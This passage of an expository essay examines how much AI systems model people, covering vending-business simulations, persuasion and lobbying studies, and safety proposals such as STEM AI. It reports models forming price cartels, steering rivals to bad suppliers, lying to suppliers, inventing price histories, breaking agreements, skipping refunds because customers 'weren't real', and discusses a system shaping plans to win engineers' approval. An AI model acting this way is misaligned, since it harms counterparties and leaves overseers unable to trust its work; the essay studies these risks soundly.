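The Arena became known for its cartels. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged about $8,000 when it ran alone. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that in the Arena it arranged a price agreement that brought bottled water to $3, and that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers, which it denied months later. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that it raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran out. Raising the Kit Kat price only required noticing that the rival had none left. Steering a competitor to a bad supplier is grade 3, because the plan works only if the competitor believes the advice.

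In June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last of the three. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that in other business simulations Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two models equally prone to forming cartels would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, so this gap alone is weak evidence of a real difference. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

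The July round had the most complicated dealings. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, Inc. Russia reports, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked management to punish Opus 5.

Whether Sol's one-cent cut was a good idea depends on what the others do next. Suppose the location sells 90 bottles a day and everyone buys the cheapest. At $2.15, each of the three machines sells 30 bottles and makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. On the day of the cut, Sol sells all 90 and makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others then match $2.14, Sol makes $19.20 a day, 30 cents less than before the cut, so it stays ahead for 127 days. If they retaliate by dropping to $1.60 and Sol has to follow, it makes $3 a day, and the gain is gone by the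 third day.

Choosing between $2.15 and $2.14 therefore requires grade 2 modeling of the other operators. Proposing the floor while intending to undercut it requires grade 3.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It suggested dividing the market so that each machine would sell different products, and it turned down another price floor, saying it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It offered a truce in a price war while planning to keep undercutting on its most profitable items. Across those games it broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. It also sold goods wholesale to its rivals at a discount if they followed its retail prices, but it still did not win the round.

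By September the behavior had changed. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded in the Arena. All three lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught doing so. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, had earlier said that Claude models fixed prices and invented quotes far more often than other companies' models.

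GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without a cartel, so doing well in the Arena doesn't require a model to influence its rivals. GPT-6 Sol may still have predicted their prices, which would be grade 2, but the published balances don't show whether it did. *AutoVend* (2026), which proposes a benchmark with many vending sites, notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded.

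### Does honesty cost money?

In May 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 and found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The model still fixed prices, though less often than they did. It did much worse than earlier Opus models when it ran a business alone, and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. One reading is that manipulating people is profitable and that Opus 4.8 earned less because it did less of it.

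Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists more ordinary reasons for the low earnings. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers almost always pick the cheapest option, it charged well over its rivals' price for a Coke and defended this as "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

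Opus 4.8 did much better with reasoning set to "High" instead of "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that at "Max" the model filled its context window more often, so it had to summarize its history more often and forgot more. If scruples were the main cause of its weaker results, a setting that doesn't affect them shouldn't matter this much.

The bargaining results are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Part of that gap may come from quotes Opus 4.7 invented, so honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 money. But Astra bargained without lying and earned more than any other model, while Fable 5 lied to suppliers, colluded, and still did worse than Opus 4.7. Comparing a model with its predecessor can't separate the effect of lying from the effects of their many other differences. Running one model many times, with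 and without an instruction never to deceive a supplier, would be far more informative.

Opus 4.8's losses to fraud point to a different need for strategic modeling, since even an honest buyer has to recognize when a seller is lying. According to a post collected by Backlist, the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model, lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among the model's failings. Detecting fraud takes grade 2 modeling because a fraudster adjusts the offer to whatever the buyer seems to trust. A system that detects fraud well has learned how deception works.

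Suspicion can also hurt performance. Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a test and interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs does tell readers that suppliers may cheat or fail. But it modeled the people who wrote the test when it needed to model the suppliers. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

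The models' awareness that they are being tested also makes their misconduct harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because the simulation might be programmed to punish collusion, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers weren't real. Petersson replies that people can tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can.

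### High prices without a theory of the rival

Programs far simpler than a language model can also keep prices high. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known demonstration. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation s and an action a. The number, Q(s, a), estimates how much the program will earn, now and later, if it takes that action there. After each round the program updates the entry it used:

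Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the next round's profit counts compared with this round's. In the basic market, two firms each chose one of 15 prices per round, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. The programs could not communicate and started by trying prices at random.

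The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. In one typical setting, profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and his colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to their earlier prices. The price war nearly always made the first cut unprofitable.

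A small example shows how a table can produce this. Suppose two machines each charge a high or a low price. Each earns $10 a day if both prices are high and $4 if both are low, and a machine that undercuts the other earns $14 that day. Suppose also that the programs have come to follow any undercutting with one day of low prices, after which both go back to the high price. With δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = $100. Undercutting once is worth

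14 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 100 = $98.60

The table's entry for the high price is larger, so the program keeps its price high.

The only information about the rival in this table is yesterday's price, which the program treats like any other variable, such as the weather. It doesn't represent the rival's goals or future reactions, so its modeling is grade 1 at most. But it has learned the consequences of those reactions, so it deters undercutting as a grade 2 planner would.

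Learning without a model of the rival takes a great deal of experience. The pricing programs in the typical setting needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its price once a day. Online sellers reprice much faster, and a firm could train a program in simulation before using it, but the simulated rivals would need to behave like the real ones. A sales manager may bid on only a few dozen tenders a year, and so has to rely on a model of the rival.

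Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin doubt that all of these high prices are collusion. They have argued that high prices can also result from poor exploration, when programs stop trying other prices before they discover that undercutting is profitable. High prices are also harder to sustain with more firms. In Calvano and his colleagues' experiments, the 85% fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models, notes that the stability of high prices in this research depends on when firms move and what each can observe. Whether the cause is punishment or poor exploration, the programs reach high prices without an explicit model of their rivals.

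Language models learn to charge high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market. Before setting its price each round, an agent saw past prices, sales and profits, along with its own notes. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents reached prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to cooperate.

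Small changes in the instructions had large effects on prices. Agents warned against actions that undermine profitability set higher prices than agents reminded that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, though both priced above the competitive level. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war, which is grade 2 modeling, and Fish and colleagues attributed part of the high prices to that concern. The agents needed so few rounds presumably because they had already read about price wars.

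Later experiments extended the finding from prices to market division. *Institutional AI* builds on a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The firms came to specialize in different products without exchanging messages. If one firm sells nearly all the cola and the other nearly all the water, each has a near-monopoly and neither needs to fix prices. In the Arena, Opus 5 proposed the same arrangement to its rivals by email, so firms can reach similar outcomes by persuasion or by adjusting to each other's sales.

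### Where a firm needs grade 3

Price competition among a few sellers needs less modeling of rivals than it seems to. A vending operator with a simple rule, such as matching the cheapest machine but never selling below cost plus 20 cents, would handle many ordinary days in the Arena. It would not earn cartel profits, and a rival that worked out the rule could exploit it, so the best operators probably need grade 2 modeling.

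The Arena may also overstate how much a lawful firm gains from influencing its competitors. Antitrust law forbids most of what the models discussed by email. Real firms also face investigators, while the Arena's management never acted on a report. A firm that may not talk to its rivals about prices still has to predict what they will do, but it has fewer chances to persuade them.

A business has many lawful reasons to influence people other than its rivals. The vending models did their clearest grade 3 work with suppliers, and that work mattered even without a competitor. For the sales manager, the equivalent is the hospital, whose buyers have to prefer the firm's offer to the rival's. Purchasing, sales and partnerships all involve trying to change what a particular person will agree to, often over a few meetings and with no table of past rounds to learn from.

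Stock, cash flow, maintenance and demand forecasting are usually grade 0 or 1 tasks, and even a firm in a highly competitive market may spend most of its working hours on them. Opus 4.8 lost sales because it left its machine empty, and understanding its rivals better would not have fixed that. But these tasks are hard to separate from higher-grade ones when one system does everything. A model that orders the soda also decides what to tell the wholesaler. In one run, Opus 5.5 invented a price history for a new supplier by lowering each price it had actually paid by about a fifth.

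## What do lobbying and election campaigns require an AI to model?

The sales manager's firm could also try to influence the rules it sells under. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make every hospital buy its supplies through one central agency, and the firm expects to lose business if the bill passes. The firm can hire a lobbyist to persuade legislators to oppose the bill, or help elect candidates who oppose it. Both plans involve deciding whom to approach, changing people's minds, and anticipating what opponents and possible allies will do.

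Lobbying and election campaigns look like grade 3 work because they aim to influence people, though a plan to influence someone can use a detailed model of that person or almost none. Most of the experiments with AI systems study persuasion, and several measured how much information about the listener helps.

### Training models to win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion parameters each), to compete for an audience. In the election task, a model read the biography of a real congressional candidate and wrote a one-paragraph speech. In the other two tasks, it wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description or a social media post from a news article. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

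GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the voters as 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two speeches, wrote down some thoughts and chose one speech.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the speech that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each voter thought:

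L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

L_RFT is the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for the simpler method. Here a is the biography, m₁ and m₂ are the two speeches, and tᵢ is what voter i thought of them. π is the probability the model gives to those thoughts, so the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting its audience. El and Zou set λ, the weight on this extra task, to 1.

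The simpler method teaches a model what wins, much as the pricing programs learned which prices were profitable. Text feedback also gives it the audience's reasons, so comparing the two tests whether modeling people helps. The table shows how far above 50% each method's win rate was, averaged over Qwen and Llama.

| Task | Rejection fine-tuning against the untrained model | Text feedback against the untrained model | Text feedback against rejection fine-tuning |
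|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.17 | 3.23 | 0.19 |
| Elections | 3.29 | 3.96 | 1.16 |
| Social media | 4.13 | 4.97 | 1.55 |

In the election task, the model that had learned to predict voters' thoughts won about 512 of every 1,000 contests against the model that had not. In sales, the figure was about 502. Learning to predict the audience's thoughts led to slight losses in two of the six pairings (Qwen's in sales and Llama's in social media). El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, and the average gains were again small, between 1.18 and 2.22 points. They also trained GPT-4o-mini itself on the sales and social media tasks, where the version trained with text feedback lost three of four comparisons. GPT-4o-mini was already playing the audience, so it may have had little to learn from the audience's thoughts. OpenAI's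 system rejected the election version of that training job as unsafe.

So explicit practice at predicting listeners added little. But this is a weak test of whether listeners matter, because the simpler method also learns from the audience's choices and may learn most of what the listeners' thoughts would have taught. El and Zou also suspect that some of the gain from text feedback comes from copying a style the simulated audience likes.

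### What the training did to honesty

After training, the models more often wrote messages that El and Zou count as harmful, with GPT-4o as the judge. Most of these rates were low before training. Qwen misrepresented the product in 0.91% of its sales pitches before training and 1.27% after training with text feedback, a 40% increase that amounts to about four more such pitches per thousand. The share of speeches with invented figures rose from 5.70% to 7.23% for Qwen and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama. Populist language appeared in about a quarter of speeches before training and rose by two or three percentage points.

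The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, they fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. With the demographic audience, disinformation in speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly, but populism and misrepresentation still increased. The disinformation test is also crude, because it counts any number that does not appear in the source, even a correct one.

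In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, so using the figure for the same model does not weaken the finding.

To check the sales result on real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. This is decent evidence that the simulated shoppers resemble real ones, although 925 answers from 38 people are weaker evidence than 925 answers from different people. El and Zou did not run the same check on the speeches. Because they compared the trained model with the untrained one, the check also can't show whether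 predicting the audience's thoughts helped.

### Facts and the listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on what makes an AI persuasive in conversation, with about 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their view, and rated it again.

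Some models received information about the participant, including the participant's own explanation of their view and, in some versions, age, party and ideology. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, while a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective than the basic instruction, as were instructions to use deep canvassing, in which the canvasser asks about a person's experiences and listens without judging.

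The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But one version of GPT-4o was less accurate when it concentrated on facts, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% otherwise. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

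The 0.43 points measure only the value of having information about the listener beforehand, because models in the comparison group still read everything the participant wrote during the conversation. Paying attention to the listener could matter more, so these results may not settle the matter in favor of knowing the subject. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. That could be because the model answered each person's objections, or because people read more of its arguments in nine minutes of chat.

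The researchers also used a model of listeners in general, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked one. This added 2.32 points for open models and 0.63 for the leading commercial ones. The predictor is a human model at grade 2, and it helped more than a file on the individual did, at least for the open models. It worked partly by choosing replies with more claims.

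Other studies disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported that political ads worked better when they matched the reader's personality. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Any benefit of tailoring is probably small, and detecting it takes a large study.

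Hause Lin, David Rand and their colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates before real elections, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 American citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers instructed the model to be respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views. The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads in earlier elections, while the Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles had similar results.

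A shift of 3.9 points in stated preference does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) summarizes the *Nature* and *Science* studies together as showing that the AI influenced people through the volume of information, not through tailored arguments.

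### Against debaters and canvassers

Human experts in persuasion presumably do read the listener, so a contest between them and AI should show how much that skill helps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

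The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and pace. In the first round, debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. People who talked to the unrestricted AI rated its arguments as stronger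 and said they learned more from it than people who talked to the limited version.

When slowed to human speed, the AI only tied with some of the best human persuaders available. If its advantage came from reading people better, it should have kept some of that advantage, because it could still have chosen the right 50 words. The tie is the best evidence that the advantage comes from command of the subject and speed of delivery. It doesn't show how well the AI reads people, because the human persuaders may have been reading their listeners well.

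In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers who had professionally raised money for the charity's cause increased them by 6.6 pence. But unlike in the earlier experiments, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because previous work had found that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

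The researchers had studied thousands of listeners and then told the model which approach to take, so they did part of the grade 3 work themselves, much as a person supplies AlphaEvolve with its scoring program. A campaign using the same system for a new purpose, such as getting supporters to put up signs, would need someone or something to discover which approach works for that.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and planning theory of mind uses that knowledge to decide how to change their minds. A system can apparently persuade without the planning kind. It may still have some model of people, since a language model learns a good deal about them from its training text.

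### Choosing whom to approach

A campaign can't talk to everyone, so it has to rank voters. Suppose a volunteer has an hour and two lists. People on list A support the candidate with probability 0.9 but vote only half the time, and a one-minute reminder raises their chance of voting by two percentage points. The expected gain in the candidate's margin is

0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.016 votes

People on list B vote 90% of the time and are evenly split. A 14-minute conversation raises their chance of supporting the candidate by two points. Each convert adds a vote and takes one from the opponent, so the gain is

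0.9 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.036 votes

In an hour, a volunteer can send sixty reminders, which bring in 0.96 votes, or have four conversations, which bring in about 0.14. The volunteer should therefore send reminders. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it doesn't have to choose between reminders and conversations.

This is still grade 3 work, but the campaign needs only a few numbers about each voter. It can estimate them from voter files and past experiments without knowing why list B is undecided. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which suggests that the campaign should talk to list B close to election day.

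Campaigns have experimented with AI tools for several years. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) describes Ashley, a chatbot that phoned voters for a Pennsylvania Democrat. Ashley answered questions about the candidate's positions accurately but gave false information when a conversation went off topic.

By 2026, campaigns used AI agents mainly for text messaging. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent more than 3 million texts this election cycle, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 86 texts, in part because people can ignore a text more easily than a paid survey. Convos, which supplies the technology to campaigns, gives its agent the candidate's speeches, press releases and website, and says the agent discusses nothing else.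 KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a human nearly always writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone replies. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, about half of which had signed up by July.

These agents have little freedom in what they argue, but they collect what voters say, and campaigns use that to shape later messages. Vector says it trained its agent to deep canvass. In the 2025 experiments, deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive, though a method that doesn't change minds in one conversation may still be good at finding out what voters care about.

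The firms' numbers are self-reported and measure conversations, not votes. Among political consultants more broadly, a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that most members' firms use AI regularly, according to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). A campaign also has to guess how voters will feel about hearing from a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their opinion, and describes a penalty for using AI.

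### What lobbyists do

There are fewer legislators than voters, and a lobbyist may deal with the same legislators for twenty years. Political scientists have three main accounts of what lobbyists provide, and each implies that lobbyists need a different kind of knowledge.

| Account | What the lobbyist provides | What the lobbyist has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Campaign money or other support, in return for a vote or a favor | What the legislator wants, what the other side offers, and whether the legislator will keep a bargain that no court would enforce |
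| Persuasion | Information that changes what the legislator believes about a policy or its popularity | What the legislator believes now, and why she would trust someone with an interest in the answer |
| Help to allies | Research, draft text, and news of who else might support the bill | Who already agrees, and what their offices lack |

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed the third account in 2006. They started from the fact that legislators have too little time and staff to pursue everything they care about. They argued that lobbyists usually try to help legislators who already share their goals achieve them, rather than to change anyone's mind.

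Suppose a legislator dislikes the central purchasing bill and wants to amend it. The amendment needs 60 hours of staff work, but her office can spare only 25. The medical supplier's lobbyist brings a legal draft, a cost estimate and a list of rural hospitals the bill would hurt, which save 40 hours. Her staff can do the remaining 20 hours of work, so she writes the amendment. The same materials would not lead a legislator who favors the bill to amend it, because he would not spend even 20 hours weakening it.

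This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who agree with them, which would make little sense if their job were to buy votes or win arguments. It also makes much of lobbying look like research. The lobbyist can identify allies from voting records, which is grade 1, and the cost estimate is about hospitals and prices. Predicting what an office will do with free help is a simple form of grade 2.

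Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that lobbyists do sometimes try to change legislators' preferences, under important but relatively uncommon conditions. Other research finds that groups also approach undecided legislators, and sometimes opponents. A contribution that precedes a favorable vote is hard to interpret, because it may have bought the vote or a meeting in which the lobbyist made a good argument. Legislators can also seek help, for instance by leaving research to outsiders who are eager to do it, so lobbyists and legislators may each be responding to the other's strategy.

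If help to allies is most of the job, an AI system could do most of it with only a simple model of legislators. John Nay tried something like this in 2023. He had GPT-3.5 read bills in Congress and judge whether each was relevant to a particular company. If it was, the model wrote a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Nay checked the relevance judgments against known answers, and the model did better than always guessing "irrelevant", which the previous model had failed to do. He did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone, so the experiment measured the reading, which is grade 0 or 1, but not the persuasion, which is grade 3. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

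Since then, there has been much less public evidence about AI in lobbying than in campaigns. Lobbyists can buy software that tracks bills, summarizes them and drafts letters. It is unknown whether any of this software changes what legislators do, and there seems to be no experiment on real legislators comparable to those on voters. The results from voters may not apply to legislators, who have staff to check claims and will remember who misled them. Making 37 claims in one conversation, some of them false, could therefore do a lobbyist more harm than good.

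### Opponents and coalitions

Part of campaigning against an opponent resembles the problem of the dispatcher and the thief. Suppose two campaigns each have $6 million to divide among three districts, the bigger spender wins each district, and whoever wins two districts wins the election. A campaign that spends $2 million in each district loses to a rival that spends $3 million in each of two districts. Every fixed plan loses to some other plan. The two districts where a campaign spends least get at most $4 million between them, so a rival that knows the plan can outspend the campaign by $1 million in each.

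If the campaigns spend in whole millions, the minimax theorem applies, and each side can protect itself by choosing at random among good plans. But a real opponent also has moves that nobody can list in advance, such as finding a scandal, copying a popular promise, or persuading a third candidate to run.

Coalitions are harder to predict. Suppose three legislators have to divide $90 million among their districts by majority vote. A and B agree to take $45 million each. C, who would get nothing, offers A $60 million and keeps $30 million. B then offers C an even split. No division is stable, because whenever one legislator gets something, the other two can take it and share it. A lobbyist can't predict from the payoffs alone which coalition will form. That depends on who trusts whom, who owes a favor and who decides when to hold the vote. CICERO, an AI program that plays Diplomacy, has bargained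 with people in a game of this kind, though on a fixed map with fixed rules.

A lobbyist has to track who controls which votes, committees and money, and what would happen if that changed. An AI system that did the same would have much of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. It might still not model its own position, unless its plans depended on what legislators thought of using an AI.

None of the persuasion experiments tests this ability, because no opponent responds to what the AI says. El and Zou's models competed, but each wrote its speech without seeing the other's. Voters in Lin's study and in both of Hackenburg's heard one side, and nobody contacted them afterward to rebut it. The experiments therefore overstate how well a system that makes false claims would do against a real opponent. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive setup made about 22 claims per conversation, and about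 30% of them were inaccurate, which gives an opposing campaign six or seven errors per voter to publicize.

Few studies test an AI against an opponent who adapts over a whole campaign. A reasonable test would run for weeks, with two AI campaigns addressing the same voters and able to read each other's messages. As in the better test of the vending machines, some AIs would face an opponent that responds and others would face a fixed script. If AIs did equally well against both, campaigning would require less modeling of opponents than people usually assume. El and Zou's training method could be run the same way, with each model reading its rival's last speech before writing its own next one.

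## Would an AI built for research or engineering lack a model of people?

GPT-6 Astra settled two of Erdős's conjectures by writing proofs for a checker that can't be persuaded. It also earned more than any other model on Vending-Bench, where much of the money depends on bargaining with suppliers. The system evidently has a model of people, though the proofs didn't require one. So when a task requires little or no modeling of people, we can't infer that the system doing it is incapable of more, unless its developers built it to be.

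Several researchers have proposed such systems. Most of their proposals would limit what a system knows about people, and one would limit how it uses that knowledge.

### Designers that do not know their judges

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a "behaviorist genie", a system that would understand materials and machines very well but could represent minds only through a restricted set of simple models. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists, who described what people do without mentioning their thoughts. A behaviorist genie could know that forty people work the night shift at a factory, but not what the shift manager believes. On the four-grade scale it would stop at about grade 1. Yudkowsky hoped that the restriction would make it hard for the system to manipulate its operators. It would also keep the system from simulating people in so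 much detail that the simulations could suffer.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for more practical work on advanced AI without human models. Its main example is a system that designs the public transport of a new city. Engineers first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger data. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking plan with supporting arguments and measurements. The engineers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

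Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether engineers can trust an AI's transport plan depends on whether the AI has a model of humans. The engineers can check only whether the plan looks good to them. If the AI knows about transport but not about engineers, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it can predict what engineers will approve, it may have found a plan that is merely convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams, so that the score measures exam skill more than knowledge.

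Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's plans are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, they approve 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so an approved plan is good about 82% of the time. Now suppose the system can predict the engineers' reactions and presents its plans so well that they approve 80% of the bad ones. They still approve 45 good plans, but also 40 bad ones. An approved plan is then good only about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% they would get with no check at all.

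A human model could also improve the plans, since riders are people. If it raised the share of good plans from 50% to 80%, the engineers would approve 72 good plans and 16 bad ones, and an approved plan would again be good 82% of the time. But the city would then rely on the system to produce good plans, and the engineers could no longer confirm that it did by looking at the plans.

The danger here comes more from knowing the engineers who judge the system's work than from knowing the riders. A system could learn from ticket sales how many people travel at eight in the morning without learning what impresses those engineers.

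Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the engineers reject a flawed plan and adjust the system until its plans pass, they are selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when the engineers reject something, while a system with a human model can test every idea against that model.

They also worry about ordinary programming errors, which can do more harm in a system that models what people want. In 2019, while OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated worst. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The same bug in a theorem prover would probably produce only bad proofs.

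Garrabrant later put most weight on a different reason, that people have to be able to check what a system is thinking about. He thought that twenty years of serious effort might let researchers tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is helping them or manipulating them. If he is right, a ban on modeling people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them.

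### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the idea into a training plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields. They would also inspect what the network computes, using methods called transparency tools, to make sure that its computation concerns only these problems.

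Hubinger argues that a STEM AI would be valuable because solving many purely technical problems would be worth a great deal. He mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, and thinks the economic gains could easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. Someone who wants advanced AI for these benefits might lose little by settling for a STEM AI.

He thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably still have goals that put it at odds with people, so its safety depends on keeping its attention on technical problems. He also thinks a system that considers only those problems could build another system that considers other things too. If engineers ask it for a faster way to run simulations, for example, it might train a new network, and the restrictions on the first network would not automatically apply to the second.

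Hubinger also thinks a STEM AI could not help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. He says none of the other ten proposals has this limitation. The limitation could be dangerous, because a STEM AI might invent technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could steer it toward inventions that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), but Hubinger doubts that this would work.

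He may be too strict about alignment. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) expect alignment research to require new mathematics, experiments on AI systems and large-scale software engineering. A STEM AI could presumably do much of the mathematics if humans decided what the theorems should be about, but it could not judge whether a definition of "what people want" was any good.

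### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI is intelligent and may know a great deal about people, but it has very little ability to act and is supposed to have no goals.

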